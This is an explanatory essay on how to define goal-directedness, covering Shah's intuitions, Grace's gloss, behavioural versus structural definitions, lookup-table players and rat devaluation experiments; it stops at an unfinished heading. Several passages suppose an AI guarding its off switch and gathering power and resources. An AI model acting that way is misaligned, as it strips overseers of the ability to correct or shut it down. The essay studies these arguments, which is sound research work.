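# Goal-directedness as an intuitive notion: consistency across situations, gathering of resources, and why neither makes a precise definition

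## What is meant by calling a system goal-directed

Goal-directedness is the property of acting as if aiming at some outcome. A person hunting for a lost key has it and a stone rolling downhill does not. Thermostats, growing plants, chess programs and many other systems fall in between, and people disagree about many of the machines. Psychologists have studied the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour for more than fifty years. The word matters more in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI might cause harm and how to prevent it, because several well-known arguments start from the assumption that advanced systems will have goals and pursue them. These arguments usually rely on an intuitive sense of the word. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum that hosted much of the debate, still described the property in December 2024 as "in need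 of formalization".

### The argument that made the word matter

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) called one of these arguments the Misspecified Goal Argument. Very intelligent systems will be able to make long-term plans to achieve their goals. If a system's goal differs even slightly from what people want, the best plan for achieving it may be bad for people, and the system will then work against them. For example, a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so without power, so if it is a capable enough planner, it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

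When a reader asked whose argument this was, Shah had no citation, but he had talked with many people who seemed to believe it. He accepted it himself on the condition that the AI has goals, and he wanted to examine that condition. The same reader proposed a version with weaker assumptions. Some humans have goals and will want artificial agents that pursue those goals better than they can, and their rivals will build such agents in self-defence. If nobody knows how to specify the goals correctly, the wrong goals win. In this version, people build goal-directed systems because they are useful, so the argument doesn't require intelligence itself to produce goals. Shah thought this a good argument, but one that allows more remedies than giving a goal-directed system the right goal.

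In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that small flaws in a system's motivations are a serious problem when the system has long-term goals and optimises for them extremely hard. But he argues that developers do not need to build such systems. They need systems that follow instructions safely, which allows for more error. It therefore matters which systems are goal-directed, and how strongly.

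### Policies, utilities and two kinds of definition

The coffee robot's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it can meet. A situation includes what the robot senses, the rules of its surroundings and what its actions bring about. In the simplest case, a policy is a function from states to actions, written π: S → A. A policy can also involve chance. For example, the robot might take the lift if it is working, and otherwise toss a coin to choose between waiting and taking the stairs.

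A *utility function* gives every outcome, or every whole history of events, a number for how good it is. For example, a coffee-delivering robot might assign 1 to hot coffee on the desk, 0.7 to lukewarm coffee and 0 to no coffee. If it takes the lift, it delivers hot coffee four times in five and otherwise gets stuck and delivers none. If it takes the stairs, it always delivers lukewarm coffee. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for the lift and 0.7 for the stairs, so a robot that maximises expected utility takes the lift. If the lift got stuck half the time, its expected utility would fall to 0.5 and the robot would take the stairs. Theorists call a system *coherent* when some utility function represents its preferences in this way.

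So far, the numbers could exist inside the robot or only in an observer's description of it. A *behavioural definition* of goal-directedness depends only on what a system does or would do. A *structural definition* depends on how the system works inside, for instance whether it represents coffee on the desk and searches for routes that lead there. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, which uses "mechanistic" for structural, points out that the two definitions can classify the same system differently. For example, one robot might plan each trip on a floor plan, while another reads its turns from a list long enough to cover every closed corridor and broken lift. They would behave alike in every situation, so only a structural definition could distinguish them.

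Both approaches rest on assumptions. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a behavioural measure depends on how one formalises goals and agents, a probe of the internals depends on how one interprets the internal states, and both presuppose that someone can list the candidate goals. The same trips down the corridor fit both "bring coffee" and "bring coffee within ten minutes". The paper concludes that goal-directedness "cannot claim to be an objective measure" and only indicates how well a model fits a system. That seems right, but it is a smaller concession than it appears, because an observer chooses the model but not how well it predicts. A goal that keeps predicting correctly in new situations deserves more weight than one fitted to past behaviour.

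### Shah's intuitions

Shah found no clear line between goal-directed behaviour and other behaviour. Search looks like a promising criterion, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. People usually see an agent as goal-directed if it goes through its possible actions and picks the best by some measure, but hardly anyone would say that an agent searching for actions whose names begin with the letter A has a goal. Many humans are also goal-directed without having, somewhere in the brain, a fixed goal by which they choose. Shah also rejected defining goal-directed behaviour as behaviour that maximises expected utility for some utility function, because every behaviour does so for some such function.

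Shah offered a set of intuitions instead of a definition, and the main one concerns prediction. Saying that a system pursues a goal means predicting that it will do whatever best achieves that goal, even in situations nobody has yet observed. He illustrated this with two tic-tac-toe players whose moves are identical until the rules change. The worry about the off switch is a prediction of this kind. Such predictions work only if some candidate goals are excluded. Shah wrote that "human well-being" should count as a goal and "the particular policy <x>" should not, but he admitted that he did not know how to state the difference in theory. When he was writing, AI systems generalised badly to new situations, which is no longer so.

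The coffee robot is a borderline case if it fetches coffee only because its owner wants coffee, and switches to tea as soon as the owner does. Shah at first held that such a system is not itself goal-directed, because its apparent goal belongs to someone else. A reader objected that doing what another person likes is a goal like any other. Shah later conceded that such a system could be called goal-directed, but still held that a system that takes its goals from others differs in an important way from one with its own.

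His next intuition is that a system pursuing a long-term goal would probably acquire power and resources, and perhaps improve its own algorithms. He called this a consequence of goal-directed behaviour rather than its defining characteristic, because resources help with many different goals, so acquiring them does not indicate a particular one. The argument about risk still depends on this intuition, since a system would probably have to accumulate power before it could cause a catastrophe.

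Shah's last intuition is that perhaps people describe a system as having goals when they don't know how it works. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods, and stopped when they had a better explanation. Similarly, someone who can name the weekday of any date seems brilliant until they explain the trick. Saying that a system "is trying to get coffee" could reflect either this kind of ignorance or a real property of the system. If it reflects ignorance, the Misspecified Goal Argument is weak, because it applies a model adopted out of ignorance to an extreme scenario, where ignorance should make us more uncertain. But if the goal precisely predicts the system's behaviour in new situations, it describes the system itself and the argument is not weakened.

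### Grace's gloss

Katja Grace summarised Shah's usage in a single parenthesis in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), written for the research group AI Impacts. She was disputing a companion post of his about an argument that she reconstructed in four steps. First, whatever you care about, you do best to assign outcomes consistent values and maximise expected utility. Second, advanced AI will tend to avoid choices that are worse by its own standards. Third, it will therefore roughly maximise expected utility. Fourth, maximising expected utility is nearly the same as being goal-directed. Shah had denied the fourth step. If any behaviour can count as maximising something, then "goal-directed" must exclude some behaviour to be informative.

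Grace therefore needed a label for what Shah meant, which she described as roughly whatever seems intuitively goal-directed to us. Her examples of such behaviour were "behaving similarly across situations, and accruing resources". She excluded flopping around in pursuit of some exact history of one's own movements, and peaceably preferring the option labelled "A" every time. In a footnote she added that she was "not sold" on this usage, since the phrase could just as well mean pursuing goals in the most basic sense. Her description summarises another researcher's intuition. It is useful for identifying what people look for when they apply the word, but neither researcher proposed it as a definition.

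The first mark, similar behavior across situations, could mean repeating the same act or pursuing the same goal. If the kitchen moves to another floor, a robot that repeats the same act will walk to the old kitchen and come back with nothing, while a robot that pursues the same goal will do something it has never done before and return with coffee. If the mark means repeating the same act, then an agent that always takes option A fits it as well as any agent could, yet Grace explicitly excludes that agent. She must have meant pursuing the same goal. But then nobody can apply the mark without first proposing a goal, which again requires the restriction on candidate goals that Shah could not state.

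The gloss also changes the role of resource accrual. Shah described it as a consequence of having a goal, but in the gloss it is a sign of goal-directedness, equal in rank to consistency. This makes some sense for an observer, who can often see a system gathering resources before being able to tell what they are for.

In the discussion under Grace's post, she and Shah found that they had been arguing about different steps of the argument, and she proposed a distinction. A system *weakly* has goals if it has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes. It *strongly* has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Grace thought that incoherence is wasteful and that pressure to reduce the waste pushes systems from weakly having goals toward strongly having them. Shah agreed that this made sense, though he didn't know how large the effect was. He doubted the earlier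 step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. Consistency across situations and gathering of resources both describe the strong condition, but they are little help in describing a system with intermittent, conflicting drives.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different difficulty in the same discussion. Grace had argued that coherence depends on what is inside a system as well as on its behaviour. She compared two parked cars, one holding a couple who are happy to sit there and the other a couple who can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the quarrel is over. Ngo replied that she had not said what a preference inside a machine *is*. She came closest in a footnote, where she asked whether something tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances,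 but that again describes only behaviour. He compared expected utility to the health points of characters in computer games. Health points have some connection to health, and one can prove theorems about them, but a surgeon who tried to build the artificial liver with the most health points would be badly confused. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, answered that a theory of health points would still be a great advance if doctors could use it to decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it would help with triage, but still thought it the wrong guide for building a liver. He prefers the vague word for now, because a formal substitute hides how little anyone understands the thing it stands for.

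### Five tests from the literature

In January 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goal-directedness and drew from it five tests for any proposed definition. They wanted anyone proposing a definition to address the intuitions behind the tests, though they did not endorse all of them.

1. *A restricted space of goals.* Not every utility function may count as a goal, or else every behaviour becomes goal-directed.
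2. *Explanatory power.* A definition should let an observer explain and predict a system by its goals, and the more goal-directed the system, the better this should work compared with a purely mechanical account.
3. *Generalisation.* When its surroundings change, a goal-directed system should adapt its behaviour so as to go on pursuing the goal.
4. *Far-sightedness.* The more goal-directed a system is, the longer the stretch of time over which it should take consequences into account.
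5. *Efficiency, with only minimal competence required.* A more goal-directed system should move toward its goal faster, but it need not be able to get very far. A poor chess player is trying to win just as a good one is.

Unlike the other features on the list, far-sightedness came up almost only in writing on AI safety, where the three reviewers found that the feared scenarios involve long plans. Elsewhere, a system that considers nothing beyond the next minute can still be goal-directed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses the list to describe behavioural goal-directedness, although the review also drew on structural proposals.

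Grace's gloss does well on the list's generalisation requirement, provided that consistency means serving the same end. It restricts the space of goals only through its two exclusions, which rule out two bad candidates without giving a general principle. Resource accrual bears somewhat on far-sightedness, because there is usually no point in gathering what one will not use later. The gloss leaves out explanatory power, since neither mark depends on whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a simple mechanism would. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger from every room of the house would loosely satisfy both marks. The gloss also leaves out efficiency, since a robot that takes a different roundabout route to the kitchen each day still serves the same end. The second mark does badly on competence, because acquiring money or access takes ability, and a feeble system that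 tries as hard as it can may gather neither.

### Fitting the intuitions or fitting the argument

In a comment on the review, Kokotajlo questioned whether a definition should have to pass tests like these at all. He wanted a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If there is none, he thought, that is good news, because the arguments are then wrong. Intuitions may guide the search, but a conflict with them should not rule a definition out. Shah largely agreed. He allowed that looking for definitions that pass all five tests might be a sensible way to do research, but he would use the definition that makes the argument about risk work best. He had already told the reviewers that a definition based on what humans find explanatory might capture what people mean by goals and still reveal little about risk.

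Shimi answered that he had tried working backward from the arguments and it had led him in a circle. He had started from the claim that systems with very different goals will all pursue certain *instrumental goals*, such as self-improvement, which are worth having because they help to reach something else. That claim relies only on the idea that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal, which is what the intuitions were supposed to clarify. He added that it would be extremely hard to prove that *no* property makes the arguments work. He thought it better to make the cluster of intuitions precise first and then check whether the arguments still hold. Ngo doubted that there was any fundamental property to find, any more than there is for tables or democracy, and preferred to ask which traits in the cluster are useful to include.

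Kokotajlo and Shah have the stronger case, but choosing a definition that makes an argument valid does not make its premises true. Somebody still has to show that real systems fit the definition, and the better it suits the argument, the harder it may be to meet. Shimi later wrote that he had been wrong to set the applications aside, because they do constrain the concept. One constraint he proposed was that high goal-directedness should be necessary, but need not be sufficient, for pursuing instrumental goals such as acquiring resources, which is Grace's second mark. If that is right, gathering resources for later use is evidence that a system has a goal, but a system that gathers nothing may be pursuing its goal just as steadily. For example, it may be trying to get coffee in a building that contains nothing worth collecting.

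## Two tic-tac-toe players that differ only when the rules change

In the tic-tac-toe example from *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, one player works out its move from the board and the rules. The other looks up the board in a table and plays the move listed there. If the table holds exactly the moves that the first player would choose, nobody watching them play ordinary tic-tac-toe can tell them apart. Shah asked what happens when the rules are reversed, so that three in a row loses.

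### The same board under two sets of rules

The first player uses *minimax*, a method for games in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. It gives each finished game a value u: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Then it works backward. On the player's own turn, a position is worth as much as the best position the player can reach from it. On the opponent's turn, it is worth as much as the position that is worst for the player, because minimax assumes that the opponent will choose that one. If s·a is the position that results from making move a in position s, then

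- V(s) = u(s) if the game is over,
- V(s) = the largest V(s·a) over all legal moves a, if it is the player's turn,
- V(s) = the smallest V(s·a) over all legal moves a, if it is the opponent's turn.

The player makes the move with the highest value.

For example, suppose the player is X and moves next. The top row is X, X, empty. The middle row is O, O, empty, and the bottom row is O, X, empty. Under the usual rules, the top right square completes X's row and is worth +1. The middle right square blocks O's row, but O then takes the top right and completes a diagonal, so it is worth −1. The bottom right square is also worth −1, because O can then complete either line. Minimax picks the top right, and the table lists the same move.

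Under the reversed rules, X loses at once by taking the top right square. If X takes the middle right, O safely takes the bottom right and leaves X only the losing square. If X takes the bottom right, O completes a line with either remaining square, so X wins. The searching player therefore takes the bottom right. The player that follows the table still takes the top right and loses.

Grace's first mark, consistency, therefore ranks the players in opposite orders depending on whether it refers to acts or to ends. The table player's acts are perfectly consistent, since it answers the same board with the same move whatever the rules. The searcher changes its moves when the rules change, but it still plays to win, which the table player does not. Shah's intuition was that only the searcher looks as if it is trying to win, so his intuition fits only the reading about ends.

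Which player acts consistently depends on the goal an observer proposes. The searcher serves the goal of winning by whatever rules are in force. If the proposed goal is instead to get three in a row before the opponent does, the table player serves it under both sets of rules, and the searcher stops serving it when the rules change. Showing that the table player can fail at this goal would require a different change, such as closing the centre square, which would make some of its listed moves illegal.

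### A score for serving the same end

One can write this kind of consistency as a number. Let π be the policy and g the candidate goal. Give each situation s a weight w(s), so that the weights add up to 1. Let b(s) be 1 if the policy's act in that situation is among the best available for g, and 0 if it is not. Then

C(π, g) = Σ w(s) · b(s),

which is the weighted share of situations in which the system does what is best for the goal. A situation here is a board together with a set of rules.

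Suppose, for illustration, that the goal is winning and 30% of the table's moves remain best when the rules are reversed. If the reversed rules have total weight q, the table player scores (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7q, which is 0.993 when q = 0.01 and 0.65 when q = 0.5. The searcher scores 1 in both cases. If the pass mark were 0.9, the table player would pass whenever the reversed rules had less than a seventh of the weight.

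The verdict depends on who chooses the situations and their weights. An observer who weights situations by how often they have come up so far will give the reversed rules almost no weight and find the table player nearly perfect. Someone worried about off switches cares most about situations that have hardly ever come up. Even equal weights depend on how one counts situations. If any subset of a tic-tac-toe board's eight lines can count, and completing one can either win or lose, there are about 500 different games, and the ordinary one gets 0.2% of the total weight. Shah's criterion at least gives a reason to favour unfamiliar situations, because he wanted a goal to predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet.

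The score also gives any player credit for filling the last empty square, so it means little unless it is compared with what random play would earn. And it penalises a weak player that is trying as hard as it can.

The comparison may also be unfair, because Shah's searcher takes both the rules and the board as input, while the table player takes only the board. If the searcher was not given the new rules, it would lose too. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as anything that would change its policy if it knew that its actions had different effects. An uninformed searcher still qualifies, because it would play differently if it knew the new rules. The table player has no way to take in that information, but it is easy to build one that does.

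### A table that covers both games

Each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or nothing, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, and many of those never occur in play. Shah had called the table giant, but when a reader did the same, he remarked that it is not that giant. A table with two columns, one for each set of rules, is still small, and a player that reads from the right column scores 1 whatever the weights. That player will fail under a third set of rules until somebody adds a third column, but for any finite list of test situations, a table can be written that covers them all.

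The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), used a much larger table to argue against the view that intelligence consists in a capacity to behave intelligently. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number, and keeping only those in which one party's replies are all sensible. The machine searches this list for conversations that begin as the present one has, picks one at random and types its next line. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers had thought of every reply beforehand. He answered the objection that any machine's intelligence would then belong to its programmers by saying that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whereas his only repeats what somebody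 else worked out.

Block was writing about intelligence, but a reader of Shah's essay made a similar point about goals, suggesting that perhaps the goal-directed behaviour took place when someone made the table. Shah agreed that some goal must have determined why the system has this behaviour out of all the possible ones, but added that the goal need not be inside the system. This explains why the table player seems to have no goal of its own, but it doesn't make the player any less predictable. If a table listed an effective response to every attempt to switch a machine off, the machine would stay on even though its programmers had done the planning.

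Such a table could not exist in practice, however. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) uses the size of tables to argue that they suit only fairly simple environments. It adds that a system relying on one can only interpolate naively when given an unfamiliar input or a new kind of goal. The paper also cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any system able to perform long-horizon, goal-directed tasks in complex environments must in effect have an accurate predictive model of its environment, however it works inside. A complete table could in effect be such a model, so the theorem alone doesn't rule one out, but the table's size does. Together, the theorem and the size argument make it reasonable to infer that a system that succeeds in very many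 varied situations somehow models its world, but they don't show that it contains a goal.

### A marble in a bowl

Unlike a table, which stores somebody's plan, a marble in a bowl stores nothing. It still comes to rest at the bottom wherever one lets it go, so it is perfectly consistent if the situations are starting points inside the bowl and the candidate goal is reaching the bottom.

Philosophers faced this problem long before AI safety existed. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, says that interest in goals surged in the 1940s, partly because cybernetic systems (machines that regulate themselves by feedback) were spreading in industry. In 1953 Richard Braithwaite proposed *plasticity* as the distinguishing sign of goal-directedness, and Ernest Nagel later combined it with *persistence*. In Nagel's version, behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the goal state by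 different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to anything that would otherwise keep it from that state. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the example of water in the blood of mammals. The kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, at rates that keep the concentration near 90% whether the animal drinks or sweats.

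The marble is plastic and persistent too. So is the table player under the usual rules, because it plays well from any board and against any opponent. Under both criteria, the starting point and the disturbances vary, but the rules that connect acts with results stay fixed.

Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau worked through several versions of this requirement and found a counterexample to nearly every one. If two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, since its length changes with the temperature. If the system needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it still counts. Requiring the forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the kidneys and muscles. Nagel's last version required the balance between disturbing and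 restoring forces to come from how the system is built, so that taking the system apart would destroy the balance. But shattering the bowl also destroys the marble's tendency to return. Bedau concluded that no purely descriptive condition would work, and that an account of goals has to include value.

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) put off defining goal-directedness and measured persistence and plasticity instead. They measured persistence as how much more often than chance a thing moves toward the goal, and plasticity as how much longer its path becomes, compared with a straight line, as it starts farther away. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. The two properties were partly independent and came in degrees. The measures apply only to systems that people already agree are goal-directed,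 and Lee and McShea set no threshold, so the measures can't be used to decide whether the marble qualifies.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley, like the marble, is an optimising system by this definition. Billiard balls are not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a push. A bottle cap is not either, because it keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back any that has got out.

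Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimising systems. A growing tree, for example, is an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent. To show what an agent adds, he puts a robot in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops there, but a capable robot lifts it over. The system with the robot is more *robust* because it withstands more kinds of disturbance and larger ones. It is also *retargetable* because a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, whereas no tiny change would make a ball roll uphill by itself.

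Robustness answers much of the marble objection. The marble scored perfectly because the listed situations differed only in where it started, and adding one barrier is enough to lower its score. Retargetability distinguishes the tic-tac-toe players better than their ordinary games do. The searcher will play the reversed game if we just flip the sign of u, while the table player needs new entries for 70% of its boards, on the assumption above. But finding this out requires looking inside the players, which a purely behavioural definition does not allow.

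### Definitions that look inside

Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed a structural definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The minimax player meets this definition exactly, with u as its objective. The marble doesn't meet it, and neither does a table with any number of columns. The definition also excludes the bottle cap, because the search took place in the person who designed it.

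Ngo thought this definition was a promising start but doubted the phrase "explicitly represents", because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objected that the definition does not distinguish a planner from a local procedure such as gradient descent, which improves a solution by small steps. He proposed six criteria, each a matter of degree, and did not claim they were complete. The table below applies them to the searching player.

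| Criterion | What it asks of a system | The searching player |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Lacks it: it computes its moves but has no model of itself |
| Planning | It considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Has it, within the game |
| Consequentialism | It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Has it |
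| Scale | Its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long times | Nearly lacks it: the game lasts at most nine moves |
| Coherence | All its parts work toward the plan it judges best | Has it |
| Flexibility | It adapts its plans as circumstances change | Has it: it searches again at every turn |

By these criteria, even Shah's model of a goal-directed player is only partly goal-directed. That fits Ngo's purpose of describing the kind of agent that might seek power over people, since a tic-tac-toe program is not one. It fits the everyday meaning of "goal-directed" less well. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves far-sightedness out of its structural account on the grounds that it makes a system more dangerous without making it more goal-directed. Internally, a short-sighted planner and a far-sighted one may differ only in a single number that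 sets how much later results count.

### Shimi's case for behaviour

In June 2020 Shimi argued against definitions of this kind. He reasoned that people ask whether a system is goal-directed in order to predict whether it will be safe and whether it can compete with other systems. Both depend only on what the system does, so goal-directedness should too. Two systems that always behave alike should therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one contains a big lookup table and the other a little man. By behaviour he meant everything the system would do in every possible environment, which nobody could record in full. He agreed that in practice one has to study the source code or other internals, but only as evidence about behaviour, not as part of the definition. His view is close to that of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has goals if assuming it has them is a good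 way to predict what it does.

Ngo replied that knowing someone is angry helps to predict whether they will throw a punch, but anger is still an inner state. Two equally angry people may behave differently because one of them is tired and goes to bed. Another reader objected that if goals cause behaviour, they can matter for safety without being definable by behaviour, just as a cause may have features that its effect does not reveal. A third pointed out that one can attribute any goal to a system from behaviour alone, unless one adds an assumption about which goals are allowed. Shimi conceded that his argument from prediction probably failed, but he kept the intuition that identical behaviour means equal goal-directedness.

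Ngo then objected to the thought experiment. He argued that nobody could build two generally intelligent systems that always behave alike but think in quite different ways, so there was no reason to fit an everyday concept to such a pair. He compared this to telling a rocket engineer to give up the ordinary notion of length because objects shrink near the speed of light. His example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of Go. The full program searches through many continuations of a game, but one of its parts, the value network, plays very well without this search. It would be difficult to tell from their games that the two work differently, but knowing this helps to predict how each will handle positions that nobody has seen it play.

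Ngo's example supports part of Shimi's view, since the reason it gives for knowing a player's internals is that they help predict behaviour. Shimi's definition is better for the argument about AI risk, because a complete table would do as much harm as a searcher that made the same moves. But testers see only a sample of what a system does, so Ngo is right that the mechanism matters for testing. The searcher's code gives good reason to expect a perfect score under untried rules, which thousands of correct table entries do not.

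Researchers don't yet know whether the two kinds of definition classify any real systems differently. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that, under certain assumptions, a system that behaves in a goal-directed way also contains a goal and a search process. The doubtful cases are systems that rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that work without search. A program may solve mazes by systematic search or by a good set of heuristics. Heuristics are harder to dismiss than lookup tables because they need little memory and work in some new situations. To find out which a system uses, researchers can probe its internals or, as psychologists do with rats, change the situation so that heuristics would fail.

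## A rat whose food is devalued and a game agent whose coin is moved

A hungry rat that presses a lever for sugar pellets seems to be pursuing the pellets. It may press because it wants them and has learned that pressing produces them. But it may only have acquired a habit of pressing when it sees the lever, as a commuter may turn toward the office on a day off. Both explanations predict the same behaviour as long as pressing produces food that the rat likes. Psychologists tell them apart by changing one of those conditions.

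### Spoiling the food

Psychologists call this method *outcome devaluation*, and it goes back to work that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe that work in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then let them eat pellets and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill. After several rounds, the rats ate less than a comparison group whose meals and illness had come at separate times. When the rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, those that had come to dislike the pellets pressed it less.

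No food came in the final test, so the rats could not learn during it that pressing led to something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned at different times, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

*Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a 1981 design with a further control. The rats earned one food by pressing and received another whatever they did. They pressed significantly less if the food they worked for had been paired with illness than if the free food had been. Since every rat had one food paired with illness, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

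In 1982 Adams had some rats make 100 rewarded presses before he devalued the food, and others make 500. After the devaluation, the rats trained with 100 presses pressed less, but those trained with 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Psychologists call such behaviour a *habit*, because the surroundings seem to trigger it regardless of how much the animal now values the result.

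Having a choice matters as well as practice. Rats that could choose between two actions with different foods still responded to devaluation after long training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched butterfly icons on a screen to play cartoon clips. Half of them saw two icons side by side, each with its own cartoon, and the others saw one icon at a time. Both groups earned about ten clips of each cartoon. The experimenters then showed three clips from one cartoon five times to make the children tired of it. The children who had had a choice now preferred the icon for the other cartoon, while the others showed no such preference. Without a choice, about twenty rewards were enough to produce behaviour that did not change when its outcome lost value.

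### Wanting the outcome and knowing how to get it

Psychologists usually require an act to meet two criteria before they call it goal-directed. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, takes them from Heyes and Dickinson. The animal must show that it knows how its act is related to the outcome (the *belief criterion*) and that it wants the outcome (the *desire criterion*). *The three principles of action* explains how to test each one. Experimenters can test for desire by devaluing the food, and for belief by changing the effect of the lever, for example so that pressing it stops food from arriving. In either case, a rat with a goal should stop pressing, while a rat with a habit should carry on.

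A simple model combines the two. Let p₁ be the probability of food if the rat presses and p₀ the probability if it does not. Let u be the value of the food to the rat and c the effort of pressing. A goal-directed rat presses when

(p₁ − p₀) · u > c.

Suppose p₁ = 0.5, p₀ = 0, u = 10 and c = 1. Pressing is then worth 5 for an effort of 1. If illness lowers u to 1, pressing is worth only 0.5 and the rat should stop. It should also stop if the food stays good but arrives half the time without pressing, because p₁ − p₀ is then zero. A rat that presses whenever it sees the lever would keep pressing in both cases.

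The rat with the habit therefore behaves more uniformly than the other, doing the same thing whether the food is delicious or sickening. If consistency across situations, the first mark in Grace's gloss, meant uniform behavior, another 400 presses would make a rat more goal-directed, but psychologists conclude the opposite. As with the tic-tac-toe players, the mark makes sense only if it refers to the goal, and the observer has to choose that goal carefully. If the goal is "obtain sucrose pellets", the rat that stops pressing has abandoned it. That rat is consistent only if its goal is something like "obtain food that I like".

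A rat that keeps pressing may also have a goal but be badly informed. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar water. They injected half of the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterwards and the others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without any reward the next day, the rats injected immediately performed less of the second action, which was closest to the reward, but as much of the first as the other group. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after the illness performed less of the first action too. Balleine and colleagues concluded that an animal may have to taste the food again and dislike it before it performs less of the earlier steps toward it. The same rat can therefore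 look goal-directed in one action and habitual in another on the same day.

### Failing to produce habits in people

If 500 presses can turn a rat's behaviour into a habit, a few thousand might do the same to a person. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to do this. In each, participants practised some responses much more than others, and then one of the outcomes lost its value.

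| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How an outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | They removed one earpiece |
| Pictures of coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | They announced that some coins now cost points |
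| Sweets and corn chips | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Sweets and popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses | People had as much of one snack as they wanted |

People responded to the change in every experiment. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on average for the wrist that was now safe and by 2% for the other. But longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to the change. The two snack experiments copied the only earlier study that had produced habits in people by overtraining, and neither reproduced its result. In both, the data were almost four times as likely if the length of training did not change the effect of devaluation as if it did.

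De Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into such failures. People kept pressing to some extent for snacks they no longer wanted, as expected of a habit. More training might have had an effect, since a diary study found that people take 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some take 254. Habits also seem to govern behaviour outside the laboratory. In one field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. The test also can't distinguish a strong habit from weak control by goals, because either would keep a person pressing.

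Habits remained hard to produce in later experiments. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) changed the effect of pressing instead of the value of the reward. People who had been overtrained for three days reduced their pressing as much as those with less training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that some apparent habits in people were goal-directed actions, because the procedure had not properly devalued the outcome. Even in animals, the effect does not always replicate, according to *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*.

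The reasoning behind the test still holds, whatever overtraining does. A person who has pressed a key 8,600 times for sweets and presses less after eating too many is responding to the outcome. Thousands of identical presses could come from a goal or a habit, and we can tell which only by seeing whether the pressing changes when the person no longer wants the sweets.

### Agents that would adapt

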